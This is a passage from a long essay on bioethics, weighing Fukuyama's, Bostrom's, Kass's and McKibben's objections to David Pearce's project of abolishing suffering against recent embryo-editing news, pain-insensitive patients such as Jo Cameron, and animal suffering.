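Fukuyama discusses suffering most directly in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), which he wrote to argue that "Huxley was right". He finds *Brave New World* more challenging than George Orwell's *1984* because nobody in it seems to get hurt and everyone gets what they want. He thinks it is too shallow to object, as school essays usually do, that Huxley's citizens have stopped being human because they no longer struggle, love or feel pain. He puts the opposing case with some force, asking why anyone should preserve human emotions if they are an accident of evolution. He also observes that no one ever got elected to Congress by promising that people would go on being lonely, depressed and in pain.

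Fukuyama answers that human nature is the source of human values. He follows Aristotle in thinking that people naturally want many different things, and criticises utilitarians for reducing them all to relieving suffering or maximising pleasure. The podcaster Joseph Walker's *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama* quotes passages from later in the book in which Fukuyama says that the full range of human emotions, including fears and aversions, gives people their purposes and therefore their values. He thinks this range matters to human dignity at least as much as reason does. He also borrows Nietzsche's "last men", who have given up every higher goal and ask only for health and safety. He warns that rulers who gave such people enough comforting drugs could bring back a rigid hierarchy without much resistance.

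Painful emotions plausibly give people some of their values, but many of those values are worth having only because the pain exists. People value anaesthetics because surgery hurts, and if it didn't, they would lose nothing by no longer valuing them. Fukuyama needs examples of values that would still be worth having without the pain. He suggests one when he describes medicine as offering a "devil's bargain" in which people lose their creativity or spirit along with their depression. The opening chapter gives no evidence for that trade-off, and Sally's recovery is a counterexample.

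Fukuyama wants governments to regulate biotechnology, allowing therapy and forbidding redesign. This policy depends on the distinction that Kass gave up, and Fukuyama's own account of Ritalin shows how hard it is to apply. In a talk about the book, Fukuyama (2002) said that attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is not strictly a disease but one end of the normal range of children's ability to sit still. He agreed that some children cannot function without the drug, but objected to its use for the many in a "gray zone". Low mood has a grey zone at least as large. He added that Ritalin came about as close to an instrument of social control as he could imagine, even though the people administering it are well-meaning parents and teachers rather than a despot. This supports Kass's warning that a free society could come to resemble Huxley's without any Controllers.

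### Equal rights and a shared essence

Fukuyama's best-known attack on the transhumanist movement is *Transhumanism* (2004), a two-page essay he wrote when the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals to name the world's most dangerous idea. He chose the whole movement, with its hopes for longer life and greater strength and intelligence. He mentions suffering only in passing, when he admits that human violence and "constant anxieties" make the transhumanist project look reasonable at first.

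Fukuyama's main argument is about equality. He argues that women and black people lacked equal rights in 1776 because those in power did not count them as fully human. Societies extended rights to them by slowly accepting that all people share a human essence, which matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists propose to modify that essence, and Fukuyama asks what rights the enhanced would then claim and what rights would remain for everyone else. In *Our Posthuman Future* he calls the essence "Factor X", a whole that combines reason, language, moral choice, emotion and other traits and cannot be reduced to any one of them. He also recalls Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made most people with saddles on their backs and a few with boots and spurs to ride them, and fears that genetic engineers could create such a division.

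The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in a reply also titled *Transhumanism*, finds three assumptions in this argument: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubts the first because the human gene pool is always changing, but concentrates on the other two. If a visitor from space had consciousness and moral agency, people would not deny her moral standing merely because she wasn't human. Defining the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, would avoid this objection to the second assumption. But then the third fails, because a longer life, a better memory or more control over one's emotions would not stop anyone being a moral agent.

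This is a strong reply to the claim that enhanced and unenhanced people *could not* have equal rights. Bostrom is less convincing against Fukuyama's prediction that they *would not* have them in practice. He says liberal democracies promise equality under the law, not equal ability, and sees no reason to expect that promise to fail, but he concedes that discrimination is a real worry. In Reason's *Transhumanism*, Bailey observes that slavery and tyranny were common when nobody was enhanced, by which he means that political equality never rested on biology. But his examples also suggest that people readily treat each other as unequal over much smaller differences than the ones Fukuyama has in mind.

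Fukuyama has since softened his position. About twenty-five years after the book, Walker asked him about Factor X in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. Fukuyama said that many animals may turn out to share parts of it, and that his dog has roughly the emotions of a three- or four-year-old child. He would protect such creatures from suffering without letting them vote. If rights come in grades that depend on what a creature can feel and do, being human matters less, which is close to what Bostrom had argued.

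The equality argument bears only indirectly on the abolition of suffering. It applies to a world in which the rich can buy happier children and the poor cannot. If everyone's happiness set-point rose together, the change would not make anyone subordinate to others. When Walker asked Fukuyama whether upgrading all of humanity at once would be less bad, Fukuyama did not defend the equality argument. He replied that one of the most powerful dangers was unanticipated consequences, because human emotions are the product of hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

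### Love and jealousy

That answer goes back to the other argument in the 2004 essay, which Bostrom's reply does not address. Fukuyama claims that people's good characteristics depend on their bad ones. Without violence and aggression they could not defend themselves, without feelings of exclusivity they would not be loyal, and "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love." Changing one trait therefore changes a whole package of traits, he argues, with unforeseeable results.

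This argument matters much more to Pearce, since jealousy and anxiety are among the feelings he wants to remove. Bailey answers it, but he takes Fukuyama to mean that nobody counts as human without the full set of emotions. He replies that most people never become suicidally depressed and are no less human than the poet Sylvia Plath. That is true, but Fukuyama also thinks that removing jealousy would remove love, and a person who could not love would have suffered a terrible loss whether or not biologists still called them human.

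Fukuyama's three examples are not equally good. Loyalty does seem to require exclusivity, because to be loyal is to favour some people over others. But favouring a friend need not hurt, so this is no argument for suffering. Aggression is useful for defence mainly because other people are aggressive. The claim that love requires jealousy matters most, but Fukuyama offers no evidence for it, and the most jealous people are not obviously the ones who love most. People born with very little pain or anxiety would be a better test of whether one such trait can exist without the other.

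If nobody can foresee what changing one trait will do, then Fukuyama can't be sure that removing jealousy will destroy love. His premise supports caution, especially about germline changes, which later generations may be unable to undo. It would justify trying drugs on adults before altering embryos, and perhaps waiting a very long time, but not a permanent ban. He gave a more specific example in the interview with Walker. Every society would like its members to be more compliant, he said, but one that bred out the willingness to break rules would also lose innovation and personal freedom. Labour camps failed to make people obedient because human nature resisted, and he fears that better tools might succeed. This serious warning about governments choosing temperaments is closer to Huxley's plot than anything in the 2004 essay.

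### Embryo selection and editing in 2025 and 2026

McKibben has not changed his mind either. In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* (2019), an interview about his book *Falter*, he said the deepest reason to reject germline engineering was still "the meaning of being human". He thought the engineering had small benefits because clinics can already test embryos for genetic disease, and added that such testing "doesn't let you improve your child".

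Fukuyama told Walker that heritable editing is going to happen, because it is an obvious path for someone with money and ambition. So far, He Jiankui is the only scientist publicly known to have produced edited babies. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls in China, and a third child followed. He went to prison for three years. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that all three children were healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked.

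The technique has improved since then. He used CRISPR, which cuts DNA and has often scrambled the chromosomes of embryos. In mid-2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, a more precise method, to change two sites in the DNA of single-cell human embryos. They did not implant any of the embryos. The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies* described that work and a second new study as a big improvement in accuracy that left safety problems unsolved. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, feared that Egli had broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. According to Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026), Komor called the study a gateway to enhancement.

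Companies want to go further. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she planned to produce gene-edited babies openly and "with good intentions", although US rules forbid editing embryos that could become babies. Her first company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders (Undark, 2026), and she started another, Origin Genomics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account, says she hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal ban. A rival firm, Preventive, has considered the United Arab Emirates as a location, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

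Both firms say they want to prevent disease, and neither offers a happier temperament, which probably depends on far more than two sites in the genome. The law so far is roughly what Fukuyama wanted, and McKibben can fairly say that most scientists refrained for years. But a refusal by only some countries has an obvious weakness, because companies can look abroad, as Preventive has.

Embryo selection may test McKibben's position sooner than gene editing does. Clinics already screen embryos, and Nucleus Genomics, a screening company whose claims have been controversial, supported Egli's research. If a couple had ten healthy embryos and a reliable test for cheerfulness, they could choose the one predicted to be most cheerful without editing any genes. Chance would have produced every gene their daughter had. At sixteen she could still ask whether her happiness was her own or her parents' choice,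 and McKibben's distinction between screening and engineering would not help her answer.

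## Pearce's defence, and how far it answers the critics

Pearce hopes parents will use something close to a reliable embryo test for cheerfulness. In his 2014 essay *High-Tech Jainism*, he imagines parents choosing a child's set-point on a dial from minus ten, for chronic severe depression, to plus ten, for lifelong bliss. When he polled people informally, their average choice was seven or eight, and a surprising number wanted ten. He expects each happier generation to set the dial higher for the next. Unlike McKibben, who predicted much the same arms race, Pearce welcomes it.

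Pearce's main answer to the Brave New World objection is "Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering", which his collection dates to 2000, before the Council, McKibben and Fukuyama published their arguments. In it he replies only to Huxley, so applying the essay to the later critics means working out what he could say to them.

### How happy is the World State?

Pearce thinks Huxley gave a supposedly happy society every feature likely to repel his readers. He adds that the society isn't even happy. Bernard is chronically discontented, and Helmholtz Watson, who writes propaganda, is frustrated because he feels capable of better work. The director of the hatchery flees the room in humiliation when the Savage greets him as his father. The slogan that a cubic centimetre of soma "cures ten gloomy sentiments" would be pointless if nobody had any. Pearce concludes that the Controllers have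 narrowed people's range of feeling at both ends.

This is a fair reading, and it makes the novel poor evidence about a society that really had abolished suffering. It is a weaker reply to Kass, who objects to the citizens who *are* content. Pointing out that Bernard is miserable doesn't address a worry about the Deltas, who never want more than they have.

Pearce also objects to soma itself. The Council compared it to cocaine without the side effects, but he thinks it is more like an opiate or a tranquilliser. In the novel, Lenina takes half a gramme so that she can sit through a lecture without listening, and the Savage's mother works up to twenty grammes a day and dies of it. Pearce expects future drugs to sharpen people's minds and help them act on their own moral ideals, which weakness of will often prevents. To argue that stimulating drugs need not make people docile, he points out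 that armies on both sides of the Second World War gave their troops amphetamines. That shows soldiers stayed alert, but it also supports the fear that states will use drugs for their own purposes.

### Would happier people obey?

Pearce argues that Huxley got the link between happiness and obedience backwards. On the theory he favours, low mood evolved partly as a way to yield, because an animal that became subdued before a stronger rival avoided a dangerous fight. Raising mood should then make people harder to dominate, and Pearce writes in a related abstract that "super-well people don't let themselves be bossed around." He reports that rats and monkeys on SSRIs climb the pecking order or drop out of it, whereas chlorpromazine, a sedative that some prisons use to control inmates, tends to depress mood.

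Pearce admits that the argument isn't decisive and that properly controlled studies in humans were lacking. His appeal to SSRIs is also awkward, because the same essay likens soma to Prozac as a mind-numbing drug.

A deeper problem is that two of Pearce's replies to Fukuyama are in tension. His reply to the fear that governments would breed people for compliance depends on happiness and independence going together. But his reply about jealousy and love depends on engineers being able to remove jealousy and keep love. If traits can be separated that easily, a government could make its citizens both happier and less defiant.

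Pearce himself predicts a good deal of state power. In *The Reproductive Revolution* (2009), he argues that once medicine stops ageing, the Earth will fill up and the state will have to control who has children, perhaps with compulsory long-acting contraception. He calls this sinister and hopes for democratic control. But he also remarks that such intrusion need not distress anyone, since a "functional analogue of distress" might be enough, and Mustapha Mond could defend his control over his subjects in *Brave New World* in the same way.

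### Boredom and great art

Pearce denies that a happy society would stand still. He claims that stronger dopamine function makes people more motivated and widens the range of things they find rewarding, so they explore more and are less likely to get stuck in fixed routines. He points out that Huxley's world is static because the Controllers have frozen science and banned books, and the novel supports him on this. His claim about motivation also fits Sally's history better than the Council's view that people aspire only when they feel they lack something.

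Pearce is less persuasive about art. He argues that what counts as great art depends on its audience, and that people admire tragedies because their own lives contain so much misery. The art of a blissful civilisation would look vapid to present-day readers, but he thinks they cannot judge it because they are "unhappy pigs" whose taste reflects their mood. McCormick, replying directly to the essay in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, asks how Pearce escaped his own darkened mind. If unhappy people cannot judge the art of the future, they also cannot know that it will be splendid.

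Pearce had a better argument in the example of hyperthymic people, who can already make and enjoy art. By 2014 he was using it, writing that there was no evidence that intellect or empathy was rarer among them than among depressives. A note to that sentence cites a book on manic-depressive illness and the artistic temperament, so he evidently knew that the evidence on creativity did not all support him.

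### Removing the castes and the conditioning

In *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013), Mark Walker, a philosopher who defends "happy-people-pills", argues that a serious objection to such pills must leave out the parts of the novel that have nothing to do with them. These include stunting embryos with alcohol, teaching children in their sleep and growing babies outside the womb. He finds it unclear what readers are supposed to imagine without these parts, because Huxley's society depends on them.

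Suppose, though, that Londoners are born and educated normally, vote, read Shakespeare, and can buy soma at the chemist's. If they take it only on Saturday nights, it is like a safer alcohol, and the objection to it is weak. If they take it all day, they will be equally content when they are promoted and when their children fall ill. That is disturbing even without castes or electric shocks because, as the Council said of soma, their feelings no longer respond to what happens in their lives. So Walker's method removes most of the horror but leaves Kass's main objection in place. Pearce, who rejects uniform bliss as a general ideal, can share that objection.

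Fukuyama could reply that the castes matter, because he thinks comforting drugs would help rulers bring back a rigid hierarchy. That is a prediction about what contented people will tolerate, and the animal studies Pearce cites are not enough to refute it.

### Unequal access, power and private pleasure

McCormick doubts that everyone would get the benefits. He argues that societies provide a medical advance to everyone only when withholding it is costly or dangerous, or once it is cheap, by which time the rich have usually moved on to something better. He also asks who would write the new genome, since parents already feel pressure to want children who match the dominant standard of beauty.

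In 2014 Pearce argued that genetic technology will get cheaper because it is largely information, and the price of information falls towards zero. He added that depression costs the world economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so treating it would pay for itself. The price of sequencing has collapsed, but IVF still needs clinics, drugs and skilled staff, which don't become cheap in the same way. Inequality of mood is less troubling in one respect, because a neighbour's cheerfulness does not make anyone else sadder. But Pearce also says that resilient children tend to be "winners", and if so, children whose parents could not pay would start at a disadvantage.

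Pearce can also partly answer McKibben. He argues that raising a child's set-point does not commit the child to anyone else's idea of a good life. He also expects adults to be able to edit their own genes, so an engineered daughter could later lower her mood. But the temperament her parents gave her would influence that decision, since people who feel very good rarely want to feel worse.

McCormick also worries that happy people will stop trying to change society. He observes that the unhappy often lead social movements, because they feel the injustice. Pearce's predictions strengthen this worry. He expects drugs and virtual reality to let anyone be "Lord Of Creation" in experiences more compelling than real life, and he asks whether people living entirely in such worlds would be safe from those outside. Feelings about invented events in a virtual world are no more fitting than the young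 man's love on Ecstasy. Nearly all the Council's objections to soma apply to these predictions, although the abolitionist project does not depend on them.

McCormick then argues that people who never have an unpleasant experience must either fail to understand the cruelty around them, live where there is no cruelty, or register cruelty in some weakened form. Gradients of bliss are a version of the last option. Bereavement is a good test of that option because no social reform will prevent every death.

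### One death and three minds

Suppose Ruth's brother dies. On an invented scale, zero is neutral, −10 is about the worst that people feel now, and +10 is about the best. Engineering could extend the scale to +100. The table shows what Ruth's mood would be with each of three different minds. The raised range is today's range stretched and moved upwards, so she would still rank events in the same order from worst to best.

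| Ruth's mind | Ordinary day | On hearing the news | With her family that week | At work that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bliss | +100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Today's range, −10 to +10 | +4 | −8 | −6 | −10 |
| Raised range, +70 to +100 | +91 | +73 | +76 | +70 |

With constant bliss, Ruth would feel no better with her family than at work. She might still go to them from habit or principle, but her feelings would not motivate her to. With the raised range, she suffers no pain, but the news causes one of the steepest drops in mood of her life, and she feels better with her family than at work. While her brother was ill, the difference between +91 and +73 also gave her a reason to drive him to hospital. The dip in mood therefore motivates her in the way the Council says feelings should.

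A fall to +73 might point in the right direction and still be easier to put off than severe pain. The overriding force of severe pain is terrible for the sufferer, but it is also why nobody ignores a hand on a hot stove. Whether a gentle signal can also be urgent has to be tested by experiment, because the numbers on this scale are invented.

The Council also asks whether a feeling fits its event in degree and in kind. Ruth's dip fits in degree, since it takes up as much of her range as ordinary grief does of anyone else's. Its fit in kind is more doubtful, because at +73 she still feels better than anyone alive has ever felt. Pearce mentions a friend who says he might be sad if you died but wouldn't let it spoil his whole day, and grants that this friend would seem unfeeling.

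Pearce replies in the essay that drugs and genetic changes could make people kinder and more empathetic. That answers the charge of selfishness but not the one about grief. He could add that Ruth thinks about her brother constantly, takes less pleasure in everything else and would give up almost anything to have him back. A religious mourner can be glad that her brother is in heaven without people concluding that she didn't love him. Kass would answer that the religious mourner also weeps, and that people in grief experience a death as *bad*, whereas a fall from delight to lesser delight is what they feel when a good holiday ends.

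The disagreement is about what hedonic zero means. If only the size of the drop in her mood matters, Ruth is grieving. But Pearce cannot treat zero as an arbitrary mark, because he thinks we have an urgent duty to abolish all experience below it and no such duty to improve experience above it. He has to say that feelings begin to hurt at zero, and that hurting is not part of understanding a loss. This position is consistent, but it revises the ordinary idea of grief, and Pearce does not defend that revision in the essay.

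Pearce tends to dismiss the idea that a life can go wrong without feeling wrong, calling supposed harms that nobody feels "ontological flights of fancy". But that idea is the Council's whole case, illustrated by someone whose friends secretly despise him, so Pearce is assuming what he needs to prove. In 2014 he asked what anyone could say to persuade a civilisation without suffering to bring it back. Probably nothing would, but nothing would persuade Huxley's Deltas to give up soma either, so the civilisation's refusal wouldn't show that it was better off.

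### People who feel little or no pain

People born unable to feel pain burn themselves, bite their tongues and walk on broken bones, because nothing replaces pain as a warning. Pearce acknowledges that the condition can be life-threatening, so he wants parents to begin by selecting variants of genes such as SCN9A that reduce pain without removing it. He hopes that, much later, artificial devices will detect damage for people.

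The SCN9A gene also gives Fukuyama some support. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (2024) describes a family of Turkish descent in which several members inherited two copies of a deletion in this gene. They feel no pain, and all those tested for a sense of smell had none. Losing one trait meant losing another, much as Fukuyama warned. But this link exists because the nerves for pain and smell use the same sodium channel, and it doesn't show whether love depends on jealousy. Pearce treats jealousy as a disorder. In 2014 he wrote that such traits had few defenders "even among bioconservatives", although Fukuyama had defended jealousy ten years earlier.

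Jo Cameron (named in Smithsonian Magazine's report on her case), a Scottish woman, is a better test because she feels little anxiety as well as little pain. In *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report that doctors noticed her at sixty-six, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a thumb operation that is normally very painful. A year earlier, her pain scores after a hip replacement had all been zero, except for one score of one out of ten. Her hip had degenerated severely without hurting, and she often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". The doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

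The researchers traced this to two genetic changes. One is a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the blood of four controls. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is only partly insensitive to pain.

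Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, then investigated how the deletion works. When they made a similar deletion in human kidney cells, the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half. In skin cells from Cameron, more than 1,100 other genes were at least twice or at most half as active as in cells from four other women. One of the more active genes was BDNF, which affects mood, though nobody has checked whether it is also more active in her brain.

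Cameron's life is evidence for Pearce because it suggests that a person can have very little pain or anxiety and still marry, raise children and recognise distress in others. According to NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, which quotes Ariel Levy's *New Yorker* profile, she did not think people were silly for crying and could tell when they were upset. This counts against the Council's worry that dulling one's own pain dulls empathy. Levy also writes that when something bad happens, Cameron immediately looks for a way to improve matters and "does not dwell on unhappiness". This is an excellent response to a car crash, but less obviously the right one to a death, which nobody can improve.

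She also has some of the linked traits that Fukuyama predicted. She forgets words mid-sentence and loses her keys, morphine makes her vomit violently, and her wounds heal unusually fast. The common variant may carry risks of its own. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* (2026) cites several studies that associate it with addiction to alcohol, cocaine, heroin and other drugs. But *Associations between methamphetamine use disorder and SLC18A1, SLC18A2, BDNF, and FAAH gene* (2024) did not confirm an earlier link with methamphetamine addiction, possibly because its sample was too small.

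One woman's case cannot support much of a conclusion. The Independent reported that her mutation lets her "never feel anxious or afraid", but the questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, and a score of zero means no symptoms, not bliss. Nobody measured how she loves or grieves. Researchers do not seem to have published a follow-up since 2023 or found a second patient with the same genetic combination. Attempts to copy the effect with drugs have also gone badly. Mikaeili and colleagues report that one FAAH inhibitor failed to relieve knee arthritis and that another caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, which scientists later attributed to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

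Cameron's burns also show that she is far from an example of Pearce's "gradients of bliss", in which an injury might lower someone's mood from +90 to +70. When she leaned on the stove, she got no signal at all until she smelled smoke. Pearce needs people who notice damage as fast as anyone else but don't mind it, and nobody has yet found such a person.

This is a good reason for Fukuyama's caution about changes that later generations will inherit. Some people would rather wait until humans are wiser. HedWeb's *Objections*, a page on Pearce's website, replies that people may become wise enough only by enhancing themselves first. This reply supports improving intelligence before mood, and it gives no reason to start with embryos.

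### Animals

Pearce also criticises Huxley for imagining a paradise for only one species. He argues that most suffering happens to other animals. He thinks the intensity of pain probably depends on the nerve cells that carry it and has little to do with intelligence, so a pig's agony may be as bad as a person's. He offers no measurements to support this, but his argument depends only on the much safer claim that pigs suffer badly.

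He then points out that the usual defences of suffering do not apply to animals. No one thinks a caged hen's pain produces great literature or saves her from spiritual emptiness. Most of the later critics' arguments do not apply to her either, because she does not need to feel lack in order to aspire, does not run marathons, and cannot lose a sense of having chosen her own life. Fukuyama's argument rests on human dignity, so it does not cover her, and he told his interviewer that he would shield animals from suffering.

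The Council's idea that feelings should fit events might still apply to a few species. If a cow bellows for days after a farmer takes away her calf, her distress fits what has happened, and giving her a gene for contentment would not right the wrong. But the obvious remedy is to stop taking calves, and Pearce largely agrees. He expects meat grown from cells to end factory farming without any change to animals' minds.

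Wild animals are a harder case for Pearce. A gazelle that felt no fear would soon be eaten, unless something else made her run or nothing chased her. Pearce accepts this and proposes to control animal numbers with contraception, alter predators genetically so that they no longer kill, and perhaps one day send tiny robots through the living world to remove the genes for suffering. Fukuyama's warning about unforeseen effects is much stronger here than for a single human trait, because each species affects many others. But his warning is about the method of ending suffering, and neither he nor Kass has given a reason to think that a gazelle is better off feeling fear once nothing hunts her.
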